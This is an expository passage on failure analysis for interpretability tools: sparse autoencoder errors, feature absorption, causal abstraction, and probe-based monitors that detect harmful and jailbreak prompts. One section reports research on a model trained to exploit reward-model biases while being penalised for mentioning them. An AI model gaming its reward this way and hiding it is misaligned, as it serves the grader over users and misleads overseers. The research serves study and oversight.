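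Inaccuracy can also lead to success. Baker and colleagues mention an animal whose internal alarm for predators has many false positives, because fleeing from nothing does much less harm than failing to flee from a predator. Suppose fleeing always works and uses 1 unit of energy, while staying near a predator does harm equal to losing 100 units. The animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If a certain kind of rustle means a predator one time in twenty, 95% of the alarms it triggers will be false, but the animal should still flee every time. These false alarms are errors by the standard of accuracy but not by the standard of success.

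Success at the task is better suited to judging how serious a misfire is than to deciding whether one occurred. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) separates a failure mode from its effects. A relay that has welded shut has failed even if a second relay stops the motor. If an activation were wrong only when it made the final answer worse, no misfire could be harmless, and an analyst could not record one that another component had corrected.

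### An idealised algorithm

An algorithm could serve as the standard for a network, as the circuit diagram did for the relay. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, using a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, matches the relation in the second. If a square and a circle are followed by a smile and a frown, the correct answer is "yes", because the objects differ within each pair.

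An algorithm M for this task takes four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and has three steps:

1. Set B₁ to 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if A₃ and A₄ are the same, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ equals B₂, and "no" otherwise.

A network implements M if its states can be mapped to M's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. For example, forcing the part of the network that corresponds to B₂ into its "same" state must change the network's answer in the same way that setting B₂ to 1 changes M's. Geiger and colleagues build a small network in which two hidden units compute max(0, A₃ − A₄) and max(0, A₄ − A₃), where each input is 0 or 1. Both units are zero when the inputs match and exactly one is positive when they differ, so B₂ corresponds to whether the two units are equal. In trained networks, the variables rarely correspond to individual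 units, but in earlier work on this task, rotating a layer's activation space was enough to find them.

If a part of the network corresponds to B₂, then M specifies the value that part should have on every input. This seems to provide the standard that features lacked, but problems arise when the network makes mistakes.

Suppose a network handles every pair of facial expressions correctly except a smile and a smirk. For that pair, the part corresponding to B₂ enters the state it normally has for two identical faces, and the network gives the wrong answer. The network does not quite implement M, which gives a different answer for this pair, although it is natural to say that the part misrepresents the two faces as the same. The network exactly implements a second algorithm, M\*, which is identical to M except that its variable B₂\* is also 1 for a smile and a smirk. By M\*, both the part's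 state and the network's answer are correct.

This is the disjunction problem again, with "same, or a smile and a smirk" in place of "face or outlet". We can call the deviation an error only if we have a reason to prefer M even though M\* fits better. Geiger and colleagues suggest several reasons. The larger system around the network may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make M an ideal that the network moves toward. M is also simpler, and simpler algorithms may predict more.

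Simplicity is a weak reason to prefer M unless M also helps us predict what the network will do. "M, with an error on smile and smirk" is about as long as a description of M\*, and the two give the same outputs on the inputs already tested, but they can lead us to expect different behaviour later. If M is the better guide, then further training might remove the exception, and the network should handle new symbols such as arrows pointing up and down. If the network fails on arrows, then the part corresponding to B₂ only ever represented sameness within a narrower domain. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which locating such variables inside language models helped to predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task.

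Predictive accuracy is a good, testable reason to prefer one algorithm over another. However, it favours the algorithm the network approximates, which may not be the one people want. For the wolf classifier, the most predictive algorithm might well be "answer 'wolf' if there is snow". By that algorithm, the classifier makes no error when it rejects a wolf on grass.

### Exact fit is cheap

The one advantage of M\* over M was its exact fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give a reason to discount it. They prove that if the translation between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, then every network implements every algorithm for its task, provided that five assumptions hold:

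- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation vector would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task, so its outputs match the algorithm's.

M does not meet the last assumption for the network that confuses a smile with a smirk, because M's outputs differ from the network's on that pair. M\* meets it, but so does any other algorithm with the same outputs as the network, however strange its internal steps. If the remaining assumptions hold, the network implements all of these algorithms exactly. Exact implementation is then no reason to think that M\* describes how the network works, or that its outputs for the smile and the smirk should count for more than M's.

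Sutter and colleagues also trained translations of varying complexity and measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patching experiments in which the network's output matches what the algorithm predicts. One task was to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. With a complex non-linear translation, accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. With linear translations, accuracy came close to perfect only for a fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's performance did.

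The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned one would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call the construction in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. In a second experiment, an algorithm that copied the first input into its internal variable never got far above 50%, even with non-linear translations. The researchers suspect that their translations were not powerful enough.

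Allowing only linear translations would avoid the triviality, and anyone who defines a feature as a direction has already accepted a restriction of this kind. Sutter and colleagues point out that the restriction relies on an assumption about how networks encode information, which may be false for some features. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that fits under some translation, but they deny that every such fit explains the network's behaviour, and they again use performance on new inputs as the test. In failure analysis, it would be sensible to fix the algorithm and the translation before examining the activations to be judged, because an analyst who could adjust them afterwards could make almost any misfire count as correct.

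### A model trained to please flawed reward models

The standards conflict most clearly when applied to a model that researchers trained to have a hidden flaw. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to do this. Its training data included a fictional study that described biases such as preferences for recipes with chocolate, for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself, and for reminders to call 9-1-1 when the subject is law. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the biases, including the chocolate bias, and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases that this training had never rewarded, including the verse and 9-1-1 biases.

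Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million latents on this model. In ordinary text, one latent was active almost only where the text mentioned the study or its biases. When they presented 100 short questions and statements as dialogues between a human and an assistant, the latent was active in all 100. Without the dialogue format, only one of them activated it, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Several related latents showed a similar contrast.

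Inhibiting these latents changed what the model wrote. The probability of an extra verse after a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the share of sampled continuations that mentioned 9-1-1 fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that encouraged the user to vote, another of the biases, fell from 56% to zero. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model switched from "chocolate" to "vegetables". This is good evidence that the model has features for the biases and uses them in dialogues, and that the activations were not just errors by the transcoder, which had never seen dialogues in training.

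| Standard | What it requires of the bias features | Is their activity in every dialogue a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Label: "reward-model biases" | Activity where the text concerns the biases | Yes, in nearly all of them |
| Label: "reward-model biases, or any dialogue" | Activity in both | No |
| Effect that training selected | Raising the reward | No |
| Causal role in pleasing reward models | Contributing to biased answers | No |
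| Success at helping the user | Not making answers worse | Only where the answer gets worse |
| Algorithm: "recall the biases in every dialogue and exploit any that apply" | Activity in every dialogue | No |
| Algorithm for an ordinary assistant | Inactivity unless the user raises the subject | Yes, in nearly all of them |

Some of these verdicts depend on which stage of training we consider and how we describe what it selected. The features probably first formed because they helped the model predict documents about the fictional study, and being active in a conversation about soup doesn't help with that. This activity is part of a selected effect only because later training rewarded biased answers. Training never rewarded the extra verses, so they are a side effect if it selected "add chocolate to recipes", and a direct result if it selected "do whatever reward models like".

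The algorithms in the table show why the best explanation of a network can be the wrong standard for judging it. An algorithm that recalls the biases in every dialogue predicts the model's behaviour well, including its exploitation of biases that training never rewarded, and clearly better than the algorithm for an ordinary assistant does. But nobody running an ordinary assistant would accept the bias-recalling algorithm as a specification of how the assistant should behave.

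An operator may require answers to help the user. The inhibition experiments show how the bias features interfere with this, so the operator can also require those features to stay inactive unless the conversation is about reward-model biases. By this standard, their activity in the soup dialogue is a spurious activation and a systematic failure caused by the training data and the rewards. Marks and colleagues wanted a model with exactly this flaw, so they would not count the activity as a failure.

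## Is the failure in the model or in the sparse autoencoder?

An operator may require the bias features to stay inactive in ordinary conversations, but cannot observe those features directly. The operator sees only the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder, which has errors of its own. If a latent is inactive on a text that should activate it, the model may have failed to represent something in the text, or the SAE or transcoder may have failed to capture the model's representation.

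### From a threat to a label

Suppose somebody asks a model to polish the message "Lovely shop. Shame if it burned down." The writer means it as a threat, and the model should decline. A researcher is watching a latent with the label "threat of violence". Four links have to hold:

- *Condition to feature*: the writer is making a threat, so the model's feature for threats becomes active.
- *Feature to latent*: the feature is active, so the SAE's latent for it becomes active.
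- *Latent to label*: the latent is active, so a person who reads its label concludes that the message is a threat.
- *Feature to behaviour*: the feature is active, so the model declines.

A feature influences the model's behaviour, and people study that feature through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In ordinary research the SAE only reads the activations, so its errors cannot affect the model's reply.

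Each link can break while the others hold. The message is a threat in every row of this table:

| Link that breaks | Feature | Latent | Reader's conclusion | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Active | Active | A threat | Declines |
| Condition to feature | Inactive | Inactive | No threat | Polishes the message |
| Feature to latent | Active | Inactive | No threat | Declines |
| Latent to label (the label is "fires") | Active | Active | A message about fires | Declines |
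| Feature to behaviour | Active | Active | A threat | Polishes the message |
| Condition to feature and feature to latent | Inactive | Active | A threat | Polishes the message |

When only the link from condition to feature breaks, the SAE is working properly, because the latent and the feature are both inactive. In the last row, two errors cancel out for the reader. Interference from features for shops and fires might activate the latent, so it matches the message even though the model's feature is inactive.

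When the latent is inactive, determining whether the model or the SAE failed requires tests on the activations, because the model's reply is consistent with either failure. The model can decline to polish the message for another reason, such as a feature for extortion, while its feature for threats is inactive. It can also polish the message even though its feature for threats is active and the SAE has missed it.

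### Five tests on 100 missed threats

In an invented example, an analyst collects 1,000 messages that human judges agree are threats. The latent is active on 900 of them and inactive on the other 100.

The analyst first bypasses the SAE by training a linear probe on the model's raw activations from other messages. The probe learns a unit vector w for which the reading w·x is high on threats and low on harmless messages. The analyst then sets a threshold that only 1% of harmless messages exceed. The probe detects 70 of the 100 threats, so the activations for those 70 contain information about the threat that the latent did not pick up.

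A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also combine several features, none of which is a feature for threats. The 30 misses don't prove that the information is absent either, since it could be in another layer, at another token or in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind probed a chat model for harmful requests in 2025, their results were most reliable at layer 20 and generally best when they took the maximum over all tokens.

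To test whether the model uses the information, the analyst removes the component of x along w by replacing x with x − (w·x)w. The model originally declined to polish 62 of the 70 messages. With the direction removed, it polishes 50 of those 62 and still declines 12. This is good evidence that the model relied on something along w to decline the 50. It might not be a feature for threats, because features in superposition overlap, so removing w also removes part of other features. For the remaining 12, the model may ignore this direction or may have a second route to the same reply.

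The reconstruction error can show what the SAE did with the information. An activation vector is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and the error e, so the probe's reading divides exactly into

w·x = w·b + f₁(x)(w·d₁) + f₂(x)(w·d₂) + … + w·e

where b, fᵢ(x) and dᵢ are the SAE's constant vector, latent strengths and directions. Suppose the reading on one message is 6.0. The constant contributes 0.5, a latent for arson contributes 4.0 (a strength of 8 times an overlap of 0.5), other latents contribute 0.3 and the error contributes 1.2. The SAE has kept most of the information but put it in a different latent. On another message with the same reading, the error contributes 4.9, so the SAE has left most of it out. Of the 50 messages, 35 resemble the first and 15 the second. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, use a similar comparison to find "absorption",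 in which other latents take over some of the cases that a latent should cover.

The total size of the error is less informative, because the only trace of the threat may be in a small error, and a large error may concern punctuation.

A second, larger SAE has a latent that is active on 9 of the 15 messages whose information the first SAE left out. This suggests that a better SAE could have captured the information in those 9, unless the new latent is itself an artefact. The model may still represent the information in the other 6, because two SAEs can miss the same information.

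Finally, the analyst changes the label to "threat of violence other than arson", because the 35 messages whose information is in other latents are all arson threats. On new messages, the latent is active on 95 of 100 non-arson threats and 4 of 100 arson threats, which supports the new label. This does not show that the *model* treats arson separately. Removing one direction affected both kinds of threat, which is some evidence that the model does not. The new label also doesn't help someone who needs to detect arson threats.

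| Messages | Probe | Reply | Reply without the probed direction | Most likely break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Detects | Declines | Polishes | Feature to latent: information is in other latents |
| 15 | Detects | Declines | Polishes | Feature to latent: information is in the error |
| 12 | Detects | Declines | Declines | Unclear: the model may not use this direction |
| 8 | Detects | Polishes | Polishes | Unclear: the model may misuse the feature or lack one |
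| 24 | Misses | Polishes | Not tested | Condition to feature |
| 6 | Misses | Declines | Not tested | Unclear: the model may hold the information elsewhere |

The failure is therefore probably in the SAE for 50 of the 100 messages and in the model for 24, while 26 remain unresolved. Someone who treated the latent as the feature would have attributed all 100 failures to the model. The 900 messages on which the latent was active also need testing, because a latent can be active when its feature is absent.

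### What the SAE leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE reconstruction error is far from random. They studied SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, open language models from Google and Meta. A linear function of the activation vector usually predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error. It predicted less of the error vector itself, between 15% and 72% depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same texts poorly as smaller ones did. In the terms of IEC 61508, these are systematic failures. They are likely to recur in a second SAE of the same kind, so it would not be an independent check on the first.

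Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that a linear function cannot predict "nonlinear error". In the middle layers they studied, this error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active latents was about the same. If this trend continues, some of what SAEs leave out will remain missing at any size.

To test whether the model uses what the SAE misses, researchers can replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This makes the model worse at predicting text, and both parts of the error contribute roughly in proportion to their size. But almost any change to the activations does some damage. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work in which SAE errors did more harm than random changes of the same size. Follow-up studies found that this gap vanished when SAE errors were compared with the difference between two real activation vectors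 instead. So a fall in performance shows that the SAE has changed something the model is sensitive to, but it doesn't identify a missing feature.

### Are there features behind the latents?

The example assumed that the model has a feature for the latent to match. The usual evidence for this is that people or language models can write an accurate label for the latent. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this evidence by training SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote a label for each latent, then used the label to judge which marked words in a text had activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for these judgments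 were similar for the trained and random versions.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, so the earlier scores were not meaningless. A model with random weights still preserves some information about which token it received, so an SAE can find a latent that is reliably active on "Paris". The label "Paris" is then correct, although the model has learned nothing about Paris. Heap and colleagues also found that latents' activity was spread more widely over different tokens in the later layers of trained models, whereas latents from random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. A good label score is therefore evidence that the label describes the latent, but only weak evidence that the latent reflects anything the model learned.

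Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and handicapped the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder weights, so that chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on Gemma 2:

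| Test | Soft-frozen SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last test involves an intervention. A successful edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language it gives as French.

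These results are less damaging to SAEs than they first appear. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A random direction in a large space is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so turning 37 degrees towards the feature gives the two a cosine similarity of about 0.6, which leaves a lot of room to learn. The SAEs with fully fixed parts did worse. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored roughly 0.6 on the editing test. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs. In failure analysis, a good score on these tests isn't enough reason to list a latent as a part of the model.

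### Counting errors against known features

With a real model, a researcher can only infer which features the SAE should have found. Artificial activations avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the features and adds them together to make the activations. No model is involved, so any mismatch between the chosen features and the ones the SAE learns is a failure of the SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The gap was wider when all features were equally common, with TopK recovering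 99.9% and the others almost none.

This was a harsh test because two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions but under 0.04 for 768. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 768 dimensions and 16,384 features. Some of these features tended to occur together, and others could occur only with a "parent" feature, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog".

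Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. They measured its precision (the share of its activations that were correct) and its recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that it detected). The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the known features averaged 0.974. If precision and recall were both 0.88, a latent would miss 120 of every 1,000 occurrences of its feature. That is more than the 100 misses in the invented example, and it would happen without any failure in a model.

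The tests also reproduced a trade-off between missing and spurious activations. SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once had higher recall but lower precision. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but had poor latents, apparently because they exploited accidental overlaps between features.

The probes did better than the SAEs partly because they had labelled examples to learn from. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which encourages them to mix features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used fewer latents than features because they expect the same to be true of SAEs for language models. A larger limitation is that the artificial features are exactly linear. Features in real models may not be, and nobody knows how many there are or how strongly they are correlated. The benchmark therefore shows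 that SAE errors alone can be large, but the error rate for a real model could be quite different.

### Different SAEs, different lists of parts

Even an accurate SAE may not give the only correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a complete list of indivisible features. They trained SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller SAE had missed, while others made it worse by duplicating information it already had.

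Larger SAEs were more complete, but their latents were often combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations because they let the SAE use fewer active latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, while an SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination and use only the one for blue squares.

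The size of the SAE affects where an analyst finds failures. In the six-latent SAE, a "square" latent that doesn't activate on a blue square has missed its feature. The nine-latent SAE has no latent for squares in general, so an analyst using it would have no such failure to record. The model is the same in both cases and may be working perfectly. Two SAEs can therefore lead to different findings without either misrepresenting the activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives a related warning in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size of SAE that suits the task, so the list of parts that an analyst checks for failure depends partly on the analyst's purpose.

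### A test for false discoveries

An SAE with tens of thousands of latents will have some that match any given concept by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with *knockoffs*, a statistical method for limiting false discoveries. Each latent gets an artificial twin, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the outcome. A classifier then predicts the outcome from the latents and the twins together. If β is the weight it gives to a latent and β′ the weight it gives to the twin, the latent's score is

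W = |β| − |β′|

A latent that is irrelevant to the outcome is equally likely to have a positive or a negative score. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects latents with scores of at least τ, the lowest threshold for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −τ) / (number of scores at or above τ) ≤ q

where q is the target for the share of false discoveries.

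Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, with the sentiment of film reviews as the outcome. With q at 10%, it selected 129 latents, so about 13 or fewer should be false discoveries on average. This guarantee assumes that the twins match the latents correctly. Enkhbayar built them from a normal distribution, which only roughly approximates latents that are usually zero.

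The 383 rejected latents may still correspond to features of the model, because the method tests only whether a latent is relevant to one task, given the other latents. A latent that detects French accurately would be of little use for classifying the sentiment of English film reviews, and the method would rightly reject it. Some of the rejected latents may also carry information about sentiment, since the procedure limits false discoveries rather than missed ones. Enkhbayar describes the rejected latents as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't establish this.

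### When the model changes and the SAE does not

Developers often compress or fine-tune a model after researchers have trained an SAE on it. The SAE's weights stay the same, but it now receives activations unlike those it was trained on. This is the same kind of input shift that affected the latent in the legal archive, except that the inputs here are activations instead of texts.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the compressed models. For one layer of Gemma 2, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, and the new one 88.3%. For the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron, the figures were 63.1%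 and 75.0%. (The second comparison is less certain. The table gives the model's loss *without* any SAE as 5.06 for the original SAE and 3.13 for the new one, although this loss should not depend on the SAE.)

Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE may be unnecessary. That may be true for average performance, but a small average loss can hide the complete loss of one important latent. If the "threat of violence" latent stops activating after compression, the compressed model may have lost the feature, and with it an ability the original model had. Or the feature may have moved to a slightly different direction that the old SAE doesn't detect. A probe trained on the compressed model would help distinguish these cases, whereas the old probe could fail for the same reason as the old SAE.

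Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs did poorly on conversations because the SAEs' training data included no replies from the chat model. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap between SAE-based detectors and ordinary probes. The model stayed the same, so that half of the gap was due to the SAEs.

### When the SAE is itself a part

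When an operator builds an SAE into a product, such as a monitor based on the "threat of violence" latent, the SAE is no longer only a measuring instrument. It has a required function, and its errors are failures of the system. The monitor misses 100 of the 1,000 threats in the example, and each miss has the same effect whether the model or the SAE caused it. The cause matters only for the repair, because retraining the SAE might recover the 50 threats that it missed, but probably not the 24 that the model seems not to have recognised.

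An engineer can also replace the SAE with a different part, such as a linear probe. Smith and colleagues compared how well the two detect harmful requests, using a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with new jailbreaks. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text in a harmless task, such as finding synonyms for its key words.

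Smith and colleagues measured each detector by the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

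This is strong evidence for choosing the probe as a monitor, at least on this task, but weaker evidence about where the SAE-based detectors went wrong. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have failed to learn the right concepts, or that the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find. One result points to the SAE, because a probe trained on its reconstruction instead of the raw activations scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

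Other comparisons mostly agree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, describes promising early results that disappeared once they found strong alternatives to compare with. However, Smith and colleagues mention work by Bricken and others on detecting biological misuse, in which SAEs had a slight advantage when the detector used each latent's maximum activation over the whole prompt.

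Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusions drawn from the DeepMind comparison, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce detectors that generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts, whatever the reason. Both points are reasonable. A poor detector does not prove a poor SAE, but an operator choosing a detector for a monitor only needs to know which one misses fewer threats.

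Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a detector may rely on. Smith and colleagues had used this kind of understanding to correct their data, after finding that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones because only the harmless set contained questions. A monitor built as Marks suggests would also depend on the latents' labels, since a wrong label could lead someone to remove a latent that the monitor needs.

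## What counts as a missing activation?

Suppose a latent labelled "starts with S" is active on "sand", "silver" and most other words beginning with S, but not on "short". Anyone who relies on the label will count this as a missing activation. Probes and ablations can show whether the SAE is at fault, but not why it would leave out "short" in particular. An engineer needs to know the reason to tell whether retraining would help.

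### Absorption

In this case the cause is the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model has a feature for words that start with S, with direction s, and a feature for the word "short", with direction h. Both directions have length one, they are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when it is active. Leaving aside all other features, the activation vector is s on "sand" and s + h on "short". An SAE with two latents can rebuild both vectors perfectly in two ways:

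| | One latent per feature | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | s and h | s and s + h |
| Active on "sand" | "Starts with S" at 1 | "Starts with S" at 1 |
| Active on "short" | "Starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | "Short" at 1 |
| Total activity on "short" | 2 | 1 |

The reconstruction error is zero either way, so the penalty decides the matter, and it favours the right-hand column. To keep the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short", its encoder only has to measure s − h instead of s, which gives 1 on "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". (The vector s + h has length 1.41. If decoder directions must have length one, the "short" latent needs a strength of 1.41, which is still less than 2.)

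Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption. They also proved that a partial version lowers the penalty. Let δ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. If the general feature is active alone with probability p₁ and together with the specific one with probability p₂, the expected total activity is

p₁ + p₂(2 − δ)

and reconstruction stays perfect for every δ. Any increase in δ therefore lowers the loss, as long as the specific feature sometimes occurs.

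The researchers tested this on artificial activations with four features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one did. The formula gives an expected activity for this pair of 0.20 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. The trained SAE did absorb the common feature, whose latent was inactive whenever the rarer feature was present. The two features that still occurred independently were unaffected.

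Absorption can also weaken an activation instead of removing it. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the common feature vary, its latent activated at 0.22 when the true strength was 1.00, and at zero when the true strength was 0.75. In another run, where the rarer feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time, the common feature's latent reached only 0.67 when both were present.

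The "short" example comes from a real SAE for Gemma 2. Its "starts with S" latent is a fairly good detector, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe on the activations detects the S. A latent for the word "short" is active instead. Its direction overlaps with the probe's S direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's, but it is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount of S. Ablating this latent damaged the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other. After the researchers removed the S component from the latent, ablating it had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model represents the first letter of "short" and that the SAE encodes this information in the "short" latent.

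Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They probably undercount it, because they only count cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. Their method also relies on ablation at the word itself, which stops working after layer 17 of the model, once attention has moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

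SAEBench replaces the ablation with a measurement along the probe's direction. Let M be the amount of the S direction that the main "starts with S" latents contribute on a word, and A the amount that other latents contribute. When the main latents fall short of the full amount in the activations, the word's absorption score is

A / (A + M)

If the main latents contribute 1 and the others 3, the score is 0.75. Karvonen and colleagues average this score over the words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly, since a latent shouldn't be expected to detect what the probe cannot. With their published settings, any latent with a positive contribution can count towards A, so part of the score may reflect accidental overlaps. They found less absorption in SAEs that allow more latents to be active, and more in SAEs with larger dictionaries. The only exception was Matryoshka SAEs, for which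 dictionary size made little difference. These contain nested dictionaries, the smallest of which has to reconstruct the activations alone.

Absorption counts as a failure if we judge a feature by its label, but it improves the training loss. In IEC 61508's terms, it is a systematic failure caused by the training design, so retraining the same kind of SAE on the same model will probably reproduce it, perhaps with different words. An analyst can also anticipate it wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The missed arson threats in the invented monitoring example fit this pattern.

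Researchers do not all use "missing activation" in the same way. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2026) applies it to SAEs that represent apples, bananas and pears with one shared direction for fruit. Such an SAE has no "apple" latent that could be wrongly inactive.

### Low sensitivity

Tests for absorption need a concept chosen in advance, such as a first letter. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that works for latents whose concept nobody has specified. Sensitivity is the probability that a latent is active on texts equivalent to those that activate it, and they estimate it in four steps:

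1. Run the model and SAE on two million tokens of text and collect 15 short passages that activate the latent, including the ten strongest.
2. Show these passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask it to write ten new ones of the same kind.
3. Run the model and SAE on the new passages.
4. Calculate the share of new passages that activate the latent.

The language model writes the passages without access to the latent's label. If it used a label that was too broad, the test would count the label's error as a failure of the latent.

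Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2. Most latents did well. The 1,347 that looked easiest to understand had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could accurately predict their activity from a label. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, and 82 (about 6%) had 0.5 or less, so they were inactive on at least half of the new passages. The interpretability score does little to predict this, as its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

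The new passages might not resemble the old ones. To check, the researchers showed human judges 102 passages, each beside several that activated a given latent, without revealing where the passage came from. The judges rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% of passages that had activated it. They rated every passage written for a different latent as "unrelated" or "weakly related". This supports the method, although people could still overlook a subtle property that the latent responds to. Some latents may also have scored badly because of flaws in the generated passages. For three of eight easily interpretable latents with a sensitivity of zero, the passages began with the crucial words, so the model had no context before them.

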